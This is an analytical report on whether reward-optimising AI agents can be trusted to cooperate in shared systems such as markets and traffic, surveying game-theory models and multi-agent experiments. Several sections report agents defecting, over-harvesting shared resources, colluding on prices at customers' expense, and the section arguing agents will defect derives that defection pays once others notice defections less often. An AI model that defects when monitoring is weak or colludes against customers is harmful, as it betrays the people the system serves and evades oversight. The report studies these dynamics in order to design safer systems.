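# Can reward-optimising agents be trusted to cooperate when they run shared systems?

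## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

A reward-optimising agent is a computer program trained or instructed to make a numerical score as high as it can. In February 2017 DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had pairs of these agents learn to play two small video games. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) suggested in the accompanying blog post, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that such research might help people understand and control complicated shared systems such as the economy and traffic.

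The agents were meant to stand in for people in simulations, roughly as the perfectly self-interested "homo economicus" does in economics, so that a government could try a policy on them before trying it on people. This would work only if the agents responded to scarcity, penalties and each other about as people do. Morris (2017), in *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, an article for Fortune, doubted that they would, because real people are not such consistent maximisers. Morris added that machines need not be pure maximisers either, since designers could give them rules of conduct that override the score.

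The doubt about people is a fair objection to the 2017 proposal, but it is weaker where the participants in the system are programs that maximise a score. This is starting to happen. Software agents set prices, trade and act for businesses, and engineers have proposed using them to run traffic signals and route vehicles. Many agents with different owners then share one market or road network, and what raises one agent's score can harm everyone else. Whether the agents resemble people then matters less than whether people can rely on them. The agents would have to find the behaviour that is good for the group and keep to it when something else would score higher, even with partners and in situations that were not in their training. Separately, the group would have to include the people the system is meant to serve, a condition that is easy to forget.

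### Rewards, separate and shared

Most of the agents in the older experiments learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: actions that lead to higher reward become more likely. In the paper behind the blog post, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each agent a neural network that estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. Training repeatedly adjusted the estimate like this:

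Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is its new situation, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values the next step relative to this one. At the paper's default of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The agents acted at random at first. By the end, they took the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and chose at random the rest of the time.

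That formula includes only the agent's own reward. Another player's gains and losses count only insofar as they change what the agent can collect later, so how the designer assigns r matters a lot. Under a shared reward, the whole group gets one score, and no agent can gain at the others' expense. In a mixed-motive setting, the agents have separate rewards that partly agree and partly conflict.

Agents can have similar goals without sharing them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes symmetric goals, as when two agents both want a prize only one can win, from identical goals, as when two members of a team win or lose together. It suggests that identical goals are most likely in practice when a single owner sends out several agents to do one job. A city that runs all of its own traffic signals could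 arrange that, but ten competing delivery firms would need at least an agreement about how to split the proceeds.

### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all are worse off if all defect. To defect is to take the private gain, and to cooperate is to accept a cost that leaves the group better off. The standard example dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The story about two prisoners came afterwards, from the mathematician Albert Tucker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Any payoffs will do if temptation beats mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation beats mutual defection, and mutual defection beats being the one who cooperates alone. With 5, 3, 1 and 0 the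 game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

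Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. From mutual cooperation, either player gains by switching (3 becomes 5). If one cooperates and the other defects, the exploited player gains by switching (0 becomes 1). From mutual defection, a player who switches alone loses (1 becomes 0). An equilibrium can be bad for the players, and this one has the lowest total payoff of any outcome.

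The 2017 paper identifies two motives to defect, which it calls greed and fear. Greed is preferring a payoff of 5 to 3 when the partner cooperates, and fear is preferring 1 to 0 when the partner defects. Either motive alone is enough to create a social dilemma as the paper defines it, so a remedy for greed may leave fear in place.

A shared reward removes both reasons to defect. Suppose each player receives the sum of the two payoffs. If B cooperates, A gets 6 by cooperating and 5 by defecting, and if B defects, A gets 5 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore A's better choice whatever B does. All of this concerns a single round. If the players expect to meet again, defecting now may lower a player's later payoffs, so the better choice can change.

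### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and his co-authors objected that cooperation in real life is seldom a single act. It happens over time, comes in degrees, and can take skill. They therefore defined a sequential social dilemma, a game of many small moves in which cooperative and uncooperative patterns of behaviour produce payoffs ordered as in a social dilemma.

In Gathering, two agents move about a grid and collect apples worth 1 point each. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival for a while, but hits earn no points, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. The researchers varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out, then trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but became highly aggressive when apples were scarce and removed players stayed out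 for a long time.

Wolfpack has two wolves and a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set radius receives a reward, and a joint capture brings a larger reward than a lone one. Increasing either the radius or the bonus for a joint capture produced more joint captures. Some wolves met first and then hunted together, while others found the prey and waited for their partner before capturing it.

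To check that these games contained dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues used agents trained under peaceful conditions as "cooperators" and agents trained under harsh ones as "defectors". They played these agents against each other and built a payoff table from the scores. In Gathering, most of the dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas. An agent that never shot back did worse than one in a running fight, because two fighters take turns being removed and each gets some time alone with the apples. Wolfpack also produced prisoner's dilemmas, along with games in which only greed or only fear gave agents a reason to defect.

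The best-known result came from changing the size of the agents' neural networks. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering, at every level of scarcity, but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute both results to larger networks being able to learn harder behaviour. In Gathering, aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone. Morris took the Gathering result as a sign that smart robots have no inherent hesitation about harming one another. That is true, but on the researchers' account the agents with smaller networks had no such hesitation either, and were less aggressive only because they were worse at aiming the beam.

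Less intuitively, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight) defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only afterwards. Hammond and colleagues cite other work in which caring more about the future improved cooperation, so the effect of patience is not consistent either.

These experiments are old, and their agents were very small. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units, or about 34,000 adjustable weights if every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Each agent treated the other as part of its environment and did not reason about what the other might be learning. Leibo and his co-authors said that their model covers only the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation.

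Recent work replaces the small networks with language-model agents, which are large language models that act through tools over many steps towards a goal given in words. Two studies test Gathering with a single controller. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a language model writes one program that runs every player, which Gallego notes turns the dilemma into a problem of joint scheduling. The companion study, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write such programs for ten players and revise them three times. When the models were given measures of equality and peace as well as the average score, they wrote programs that split the map into territories and involved no shooting. When they were given only the average score, they included combat routines that wasted moves, although the totals were about the same. A common score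 therefore removes the reason to attack, but whoever writes the program still has to find a good plan.

When agents have separate rewards, the outcome looks more like the 2017 result. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Leibo co-authored, tested eight language models in an orchard where apples grow back only while other apples remain nearby. Five copies of one model played together, each saw only its own score, and they could not talk. No team kept the orchard alive through a full trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did best because its agents worked out that they should wait for regrowth. But from the third trial on, nearly all of them stated the fear motive in their notes, writing that holding back did not benefit them because the others would strip the trees anyway.

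### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents by what the agents are after and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. In one of the report's own experiments, two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model, had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right, the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. Neither convention was wrong, and neither agent stood to gain by blocking the road.

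Conflict, in the report's broad sense, is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where one agent could be made better off without making another worse off. Examples include wars, lawsuits, depleted fisheries, and an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also counts. Taken literally, the definition excludes one-sided exploitation, where the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, because any other outcome would leave the exploiter worse off. An outcome can therefore be uncooperative without counting as conflict.

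Collusion is cooperation that someone else has good reason not to want. Markets are the usual example. Customers depend on sellers competing, so pricing programs that learn to keep prices up together harm customers by cooperating with each other. In Wolfpack, the wolves' cooperation similarly harms the prey.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. The behaviour of larger networks in Gathering fits this, though such a small experiment is only weak evidence.

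It also means that "trusted to cooperate" is incomplete unless we specify with whom. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes agents whose training took into account that their partners were learning too. In a two-player game about cleaning up a shared resource, they cooperated with partners of the same kind and exploited naive ones. Testing them only against each other would have missed the exploitation. Conversely, when Guo and colleagues put one Claude Opus 5.5 agent among four other models in a game of that type, it kept cleaning the river while two of the others almost stopped, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In the orchard, the same model stopped holding back, and the apples ran out as fast as they did for teams of the other models.

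### What it would mean to trust them

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, this requires A to rely on B to be able and willing to do X. Many philosophers think trust requires more than that. Annette Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas an alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints us. By that standard, it may make no sense to trust a traffic signal, however good its software. On other accounts, which the encyclopedia groups as "risk-assessment views", people trust someone whenever they judge the risk of relying on them to be low, whatever that person's motives.

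In this report, trust means a justified expectation about behaviour under stated conditions. The expectation is justified if it rests on good evidence, even if it turns out to be wrong. For agents in a shared system, it must specify at least four things: who holds the expectation (A), which agents it concerns (B), whom they are expected to cooperate with (C), and under what conditions (D). Miscoordination is then mostly a failure of competence, and conflict is mostly a failure of willingness, if a program can be said to be willing. Collusion occurs when the agents in B cooperate with someone other than C.

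Whether agents cooperate depends heavily on conditions such as who receives which reward, how well the agents know their co-players (the other agents or people acting in the same environment), what happens to an agent that defects, and how large the group is. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models write strategies for three social dilemmas, some under instructions to be selfish and some to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever set-up earned more. When the agents played in groups of four, they achieved between 57% and 91% of the possible range of group welfare, depending on the game. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over in all three games, and the figure fell to between 4% and 23%. The simulated users respond only to payoffs, which makes conditions harsher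 than in real life. Even so, Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments will need reputation systems, channels of communication or limits on what agents may do.

People take roughly three positions on this question. Some think agents can learn to cooperate, given suitable training and partners they will meet again. Others think agents rewarded for their own results will defect whenever defecting earns them more reward, however well they behaved in training. A third group thinks trust should rest on mechanisms and very little on the agents themselves. Mechanisms are rules of the system, such as tolls, fines, contracts and reputation records, that change how much reward an action brings.

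## The case that agents can learn to cooperate

The strongest form of the optimistic position is that even a purely self-interested agent will cooperate if it gives enough weight to later rounds and its partners respond to what it does. Defecting then brings a gain now and a loss later, and the agent only has to learn that the loss is larger.

### How much the future has to matter

Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and suppose A and B play round after round. B follows a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever. If A always cooperates, it gets 3 in every round. Each round counts δ times as much as the one before, so the total is

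3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If A defects now, it gets 5 once. B defects from then on, and the best A can do is defect too, for 1 a round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

At δ = 0.99, the default in DeepMind's 2017 experiments, cooperating is worth 300 and defecting 104. δ can also be read as the chance of another round. Players who value all rounds equally can then sustain cooperation if that chance is at least 50%. B's threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting for good, neither gains by switching alone.

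The derivation assumes that the same players keep meeting, that each sees what the other did, and that nobody knows which round is the last. If both know that the game ends at round 100, neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Cooperating in round 99 then can't affect what happens in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to round 1.

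Visibility matters because agents can mistake a slip for an attack. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes agents that infer each other's intentions from actions that sometimes go wrong. After a slip, one agent may retaliate. Its partner correctly takes the retaliation as hostile and retaliates in turn, which can turn cooperation into lasting hostility. The damage was temporary when the partner played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

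Even when all the assumptions hold, a δ above 0.5 only makes mutual cooperation possible. Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every δ, and some very unfair arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose A defects every second round while B always cooperates, and both punish any departure from this pattern with permanent defection. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B would get only 1 per round under permanent mutual defection, so it has no reason to break the pattern once δ is above about 0.84. According to the "folk theorems" of game theory, which *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* cites, most games of any complexity have infinitely many equilibria. The optimists therefore also need to explain how agents that learn by trial and error would reach a good one.

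### Changing the reward

Ordinary learners usually don't learn to cooperate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that when researchers trained agents independently on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents defected continuously. An agent that tries cooperating while its partner still defects gets a reward of 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting, so it learns to stop cooperating.

One early remedy was to change what counts as reward. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes:

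U = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

The researchers compare the α term to envy and the β term to guilt. In a single prisoner's dilemma, the β term reduces the reward for exploiting a cooperator to 5 − 5β. When β is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 from cooperating, so greed is no longer a reason to defect. An agent may still defect for fear of being exploited, and envy strengthens that motive.

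Hughes and his co-authors tested the idea on groups of five in two games. Harvest has the same kind of orchard as the language-model experiment by Guo and colleagues. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Agents could also fine each other, and each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Standard learning agents failed in both games. Groups of guilty agents did well in Cleanup, where two of the five regularly cleaned. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent stopped the others from overharvesting by fining them. The group lost a huge share of its points to these fines.

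Timing seems to explain much of this. Guilt and envy give an agent immediate feedback about harm that would otherwise show up much later, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed that feedback. But the experiment gives only limited support to the optimistic position. The agents were no longer purely self-interested, they had to see everybody's rewards, and guilt-prone agents were easy to exploit unless nearly everyone in the group was guilt-prone too. A firm competing with others would have little reason to build guilt into its own agent.

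### Agents that anticipate their partner's learning

A second approach leaves the reward alone. An ordinary learner adjusts its strategy a to increase V(a, b), its expected score against its partner's current strategy b. With the method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced, known as LOLA, the agent instead increases

V(a, b + Δb)

where Δb is the step that the partner's own learning is about to take. That step depends on a, so the agent can now take into account that its behaviour today changes what its partner learns. LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat without anyone having programmed it, which surprised the researchers.

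For years it was unclear why this should lead to cooperation, because the obvious use of such foresight is exploitation. Suppose A cooperates 60% of the time after B has cooperated, and never after B has defected. B averages 1.8 a round if it always cooperates and 1 if it always defects, so a learner in B's place moves towards cooperating. When B always cooperates, A averages 3.8. Game theorists call this kind of strategy extortion. The learning-aware agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* used it to exploit naive learners, which treat their partner as fixed. But when two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and they ended up cooperating.

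The agents needed both kinds of partner to learn to cooperate. They learned from naive learners that influencing a partner increases their reward, and from other extorters that taking the larger share doesn't work on everyone. A pool of only learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection. LOLA combines the two lessons, provided each agent looks only a few learning steps ahead. When the agents looked many steps ahead, they tried to extort each other and both scored badly.

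LOLA requires the partner's payoffs, strategy and way of learning, which a competitor would be unlikely to disclose. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, removed that requirement in November. They trained a separate network to adjust an agent's strategy after every 20-round match, using only the agent's own payoffs and observations. In a prisoner's dilemma that again rewarded mutual cooperation with 3 and exploitation with 5, two copies of the agent cooperated in 93.4% of rounds over 50 matches, and in 99.8% towards the end. Against a naive learner, the agent ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent keeping its final strategy throughout, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high rate of cooperation therefore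 depended on how the agent's strategy changed over time.

The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence than it looks. When the agent met itself in training, Lee and colleagues gave both copies the average of their two scores. The copies therefore shared a reward, even though each agent uses only its own experience once deployed. In the more complex Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid, the learned rule became ordinary reinforcement learning and did not shape its partner.

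*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that can handle more than two agents when each sees only part of the situation. It favours actions that benefit a co-player when the agent's own recent results have been better than expected, and actions that harm the co-player when they have been worse. This is roughly tit-for-tat, with good and bad results in place of cooperation and defection. However, Lee and colleagues left the method out of their tournament because their reproduction of it failed their checks.

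### Cooperation from varied partners

The most important result for this position came in February 2026, when Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got agents to cooperate without a special mechanism for predicting a partner's learning. They reasoned that an agent facing many kinds of partner will learn to work out, during the game, whom it is playing with.

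The agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent was a small recurrent network that read the whole history of the current game. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed during a game, but its behaviour could change as the history grew, which is called in-context learning. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple players. For each simple player, the researchers drew five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Nobody told the agent which kind of partner it had.

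The researchers trained agents with two methods. In A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning, each agent treats the others as part of its environment. The second method, which they call Predictive Policy Improvement, trains the network to predict the rest of the game and then favours actions that lead to higher predicted reward. With both methods, agents settled on mutual cooperation across ten runs with different random starting points.

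The researchers then removed one ingredient at a time. Without the random players, the agents ended in mutual defection. More surprisingly, the same happened when they kept the random players but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. An agent that already knows its partner has no need to adapt during the game, so the partner has nothing to influence. The grim-trigger threshold was again a discount factor of 0.5, and the A2C agents used 0.99, so impatience was hardly the problem.

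To trace the cause, the team rebuilt the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random players. Within a single game, it learned to identify its partner's strategy and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion: it exploited the first agent's readiness to adapt and pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms.
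3. They trained two such extorters against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change, so that both became more cooperative from one game to the next.

In the full experiment, all of this happens at once. The random players keep the agents adaptable, which exposes them to extortion, and when the agents extort each other, they end up cooperating.

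The third stage was less reliable with A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, depending on the random starting point. The game also had a fixed length, which Weis and colleagues consider close enough to an endless game for networks this small. A more capable agent might work out that it can defect in round 100, the final round, without being punished.

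Weis and her co-authors see this as a promising route for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's language-model agents, because these models already learn in context and train on very varied material. It is still a conjecture that the method would work for them. The language models in the orchard experiment by Guo and colleagues could also adapt in context, but they still stripped the trees. However, nobody had trained those models against one another for reward, which is the part of the method that turns extortion into cooperation.

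### Reputation and reciprocity

In a large population an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, so the threat of retaliation has to come from others. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called COOPER for this case. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Before choosing an action, it blends in the scores its neighbours report. Afterwards it updates its partner's score using their last two encounters. The agents learned how to assign and use scores from the rewards of the game, with an added penalty for straying far from their neighbours' opinions. The researchers did not define what a high score means.

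Ten agents met in random pairs to play a donation game, in which one agent can give up some reward so that the other gains a larger one. COOPER agents learned to cooperate, but agents trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, ended up defecting. Cooperation dropped when the researchers removed gossip and never appeared when they removed direct experience. In another test, they placed one COOPER agent in a group of players that cooperate only with partners of good reputation. Without the COOPER agent, these players would all defect. It earned a good reputation and rated its partners well in return, and cooperation spread through the group.

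There are reasons for caution. The comparison with PPO used an easy version of the game, with a benefit five times the cost, and the improvement in the Coin Game was only moderate. The agents also learned an odd norm. When they could all gossip with each other, they tended to defect on partners they had recently cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had defected on. That looks more like taking turns than rewarding good conduct, and an outsider who behaved well might not do well under it.

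*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method for dealing with a partner that has not learned to cooperate. The agent predicts how its partner will respond to each possible action. It then uses its own estimates of future reward to work out what the outcome would be worth to it in its partner's place. Adding this value to its own gives a cooperative policy, and subtracting it gives a hostile one. The agent starts out cooperating, keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what a cooperator would do, and switches to the hostile policy for a set number of steps when the total gets too high.

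In a prisoner's dilemma where the best joint score was 6, two PPO agents scored 2 in total. A PPO agent paired with the switching agent reached a joint score of 5.99, even when both were learning from scratch. Without the switch, the PPO agent exploited its cooperative partner, scoring 3.7 to the partner's 0.7. In a two-player version of Cleanup, the agent that always cooperated had a higher average joint score than the switching agent, 18 against 16, but the results varied too much between runs to separate the two clearly. Morri and colleagues suggest that punishment helps less where the main difficulty is dividing up the work. They also restrict the method to two players, because with more players it isn't obvious who defected and whom to punish.

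### When learning agents stay cooperative

These experiments each find cooperation in particular games, but in September Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived general conditions for cooperation in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. They treat learning as a process that changes agents' estimates of future reward, and ask where those estimates can settle. A pattern of behaviour is stable, meaning that small disturbances die out, if each agent's prescribed action earns strictly more over time than the alternative when everybody follows the pattern.

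In their basic game, a player who cooperates gives up c and the partner gains b. The last column of the table uses the values from their simulations, including b = 5 and c = 1.

| Setting | Cooperation is stable if | With the simulated values |
|---|---|---|
| Same two players, permanent punishment | δ > c / b | δ > 0.2 |
| Same two players, one round of punishment | δ > c / (b − c) | δ > 0.25 |
| Changing partners, with reputations visible a fraction q of the time | δq > c / b | δ > 0.22 |
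| Two players whose environment degrades after any defection, lowering the benefit from b₁ to b₂ | δ > c / (b₁ − b₂) | δ > 0.33 |
| Groups of k, where degradation lowers the return on contributions from r₁ to r₂ | k < r₁ + δ(r₁ − r₂) | at most 4 members |

Cooperation requires patient agents, benefits that are large compared with what agents give up, defection that others notice, and small groups. The first row applies the threshold derived above to this game. Permanent punishment needs the least patience, but one random move can end cooperation for good. In the simulations, agents that started out defecting learned win-stay, lose-shift instead, the more forgiving strategy in the second row. Tit-for-tat is not stable at all, because a patient agent that faces it does better by always cooperating, and then no longer punishes anyone.

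Whether win-stay, lose-shift is stable depends heavily on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting against it gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3). The later loss counts for less, so no amount of patience makes this forgiving strategy stable. Geng and colleagues simulated very favourable conditions, with a benefit five times the cost and a δ of 0.999. Patience also helps only if partners can punish defection later, and in Gathering it made agents more aggressive.

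Stability also doesn't guarantee that agents will reach cooperation, since mutual defection can be stable too. Geng and colleagues found that agents learning from small samples of experience have noisier estimates, and this noise can move them out of mutual defection, but also out of cooperation. In the case they worked out, the agents spent more time cooperating only when cooperation was the safer choice for an agent unsure of its partner.

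### Roads and markets

Proponents conclude that designers of real systems can make cooperation likely by training agents to value long-term results, letting them meet the same partners repeatedly, keeping records of behaviour and varying the partners in training. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) add in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* that an agent ready for strangers must cooperate with like-minded partners and resist exploitation by others, both of which need to be tested with unfamiliar partners.

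A road network meets the assumptions only in some places. Two neighbouring traffic signals with different owners come close to meeting them, because they interact every few minutes for years, sensors can count the vehicles each one sends on, and the interaction has no known end date. Two cars that meet at a junction will probably never meet again, so any consequences would have to come from a reputation that follows each car. Congestion involves thousands of vehicles, far more than the handful that the group condition allows, and a driver stuck in a queue can't tell who caused it.

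Markets with few sellers and public prices best fit the conditions for cooperation, because the same firms compete every day, see each other's prices within minutes, and don't expect the market to close on a known date. Secret discounts or a constant flow of new sellers would weaken the fit. But in such a market the sellers learn to cooperate with each other, and the same threshold determines how patient they must be to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

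## The case that agents rewarded for their own results will defect

Sceptics can accept almost all of the optimists' case, because it explains cooperation by showing that cooperating increases agents' rewards. If that is why agents cooperate, they should stop when cooperating no longer does so. Two traffic signals that hold back vehicles for each other's benefit are doing what their rewards favour under present conditions, and those conditions can change without anyone altering the signals' software.

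The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how abrupt the change could be. Keep the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, but suppose that B notices a defection only with probability p, and defects for ever once it has noticed one. By defecting now, A gains 2. With probability p, it then loses 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ / (1 − δ) today. Cooperating is at least as good if

p × 2δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, and therefore δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p)

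If B notices every defection, the threshold is 0.5, as before. If B notices one in five, it is 0.83, and if B notices one in ten, it is 0.91. An agent with a δ of 0.9 should therefore cooperate when B notices one in five and defect when B notices one in ten. Scarcity can also raise the threshold by increasing the temptation to defect, as it seems to have done in Gathering. If exploiting a cooperator brings 9 instead of 5, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 even when B notices every defection. A shorter time horizon lowers δ itself.

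A year of cooperation under good monitoring is therefore weak evidence of how the same agent would behave under poor monitoring. But the formula also gives the optimists some support, because at a δ of 0.99, B needs to notice only slightly more than one defection in a hundred.

### A known last round

The optimists' derivation assumed that nobody knows which round is the last, because cooperation otherwise unravels backwards from it. Each step brings only a small gain. Suppose two agents have learned to cooperate for 100 rounds and to answer any defection with permanent defection. Each scores 300. An agent that defects only in round 100 scores 99 × 3 + 5 = 302. Once both do this, each scores 298, and an agent that starts defecting in round 99 gets 98 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 300. Each time an agent starts defecting one round earlier, it gains 2 points, but once the other follows, both score 2 points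 less than before. Eventually both defect in every round and score 100 each.

A learner could easily miss gains this small, since 2 points in 300 is less than 1% and the randomness of training can hide it. This may be partly why the agents trained by Weis and colleagues kept cooperating in games of exactly 100 rounds. A language model would not have to discover the steps one at a time, because the argument is in game theory textbooks.

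Optimists reply that real interactions seldom have a known end, so agents cannot reason backwards from a last round to defecting in every earlier one. This is a good reply for most markets and roads, but contracts and licences expire on known dates, and operators retire old software on a schedule.

The agent may also have a shorter time horizon than the market. Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes and adds up the reward within each one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeking AI as one that wants high reward in the current episode. If a pricing agent's training treated each day as an episode, the last sale of the day would be a last round for the agent, even though it would face the same competitors the next day. Designers can avoid this by training on longer episodes, but that makes learning slower and noisier.

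### Large groups

Sceptics also argue that agents get less back from contributing as the group grows. In a public goods game, each player receives 10 units and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and shares it equally among all the players, whether or not they gave anything. If everyone gives all 10 units, each player ends up with 20. But in a group of n, each unit given returns only 2/n to the giver, which is 0.5 among 4 players and 0.02 among 100.

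| | 4 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the giver on each unit given | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Gain from keeping all 10 units while the others give | 5 | 9.8 |
| Loss this causes each other player | 5 | 0.2 |
| Lowest δ at which the threat that everyone stops giving for good prevents this | 0.33 | 0.495 |
| Chance that nobody defects by accident in a round, if each player does so 1% of the time | 96% | 37% |

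The large group needs only a little more patience than the small one, and the threshold never exceeds 0.5 however large the group becomes. The threat is the weak point, because all 99 others would have to stop giving for good after one player kept 10 units, although each of them lost only 0.2, or 1% of its income, and might not notice. If each player failed to give by accident 1% of the time, somebody would set off the punishment in most rounds. Cooperation would survive accidents under a milder punishment, but that would deter less and still hurt the players who had contributed. These problems help explain why selfish instructions took over in the groups of 64 that Willis and colleagues simulated.

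People do sustain cooperation in large groups, however. The political economist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations with agreed limits, monitors and penalties. Sceptics can accept this, because monitors and penalties work largely by deterring defection. That is a reason to rely on the institutions that impose them, but not to expect restraint from an agent outside those institutions.

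### Operators choose the agents that win

Even if training produced agents that cooperate at their own expense, competing operators would still decide which agents to keep running. Suppose a share x of the agents in a market always cooperate, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random for a single round. A cooperator earns 3x on average, while a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x, which is 1 + x more whatever the mix. If operators copy whichever agent earns more, the cooperators disappear even if no agent learns anything. Average earnings then fall to 1, compared with 3 when all agents cooperate.

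This model is biased against cooperation, because its cooperators never respond to what their partners do. If they instead play tit-for-tat for ten rounds with each partner, two cooperators earn 30 each. A tit-for-tat player earns 9 against a defector, which earns 14, and two defectors earn 10 each. Tit-for-tat then earns more on average than defection once it makes up more than 1/17 (about 6%) of the population. Selection by profit therefore removes unconditional generosity much more reliably than it removes reciprocity. But if every match lasts exactly ten rounds, an agent that plays tit-for-tat and defects in the tenth earns 32 against a tit-for-tat player, so operators would copy that strategy next. Copying alone can then start to unravel cooperation, even if no agent reasons about the last round.

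Whether agents cooperate also depends on how their success is measured. Suppose two firms compete for one contract, and each judges its agent by how far it is ahead of the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both score 0, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets −5. Permanent mutual defection is therefore no longer a punishment, and no δ below 1 makes cooperation the better choice. The effect is weaker in a market with many firms, where two of them can get ahead of the rest by cooperating.

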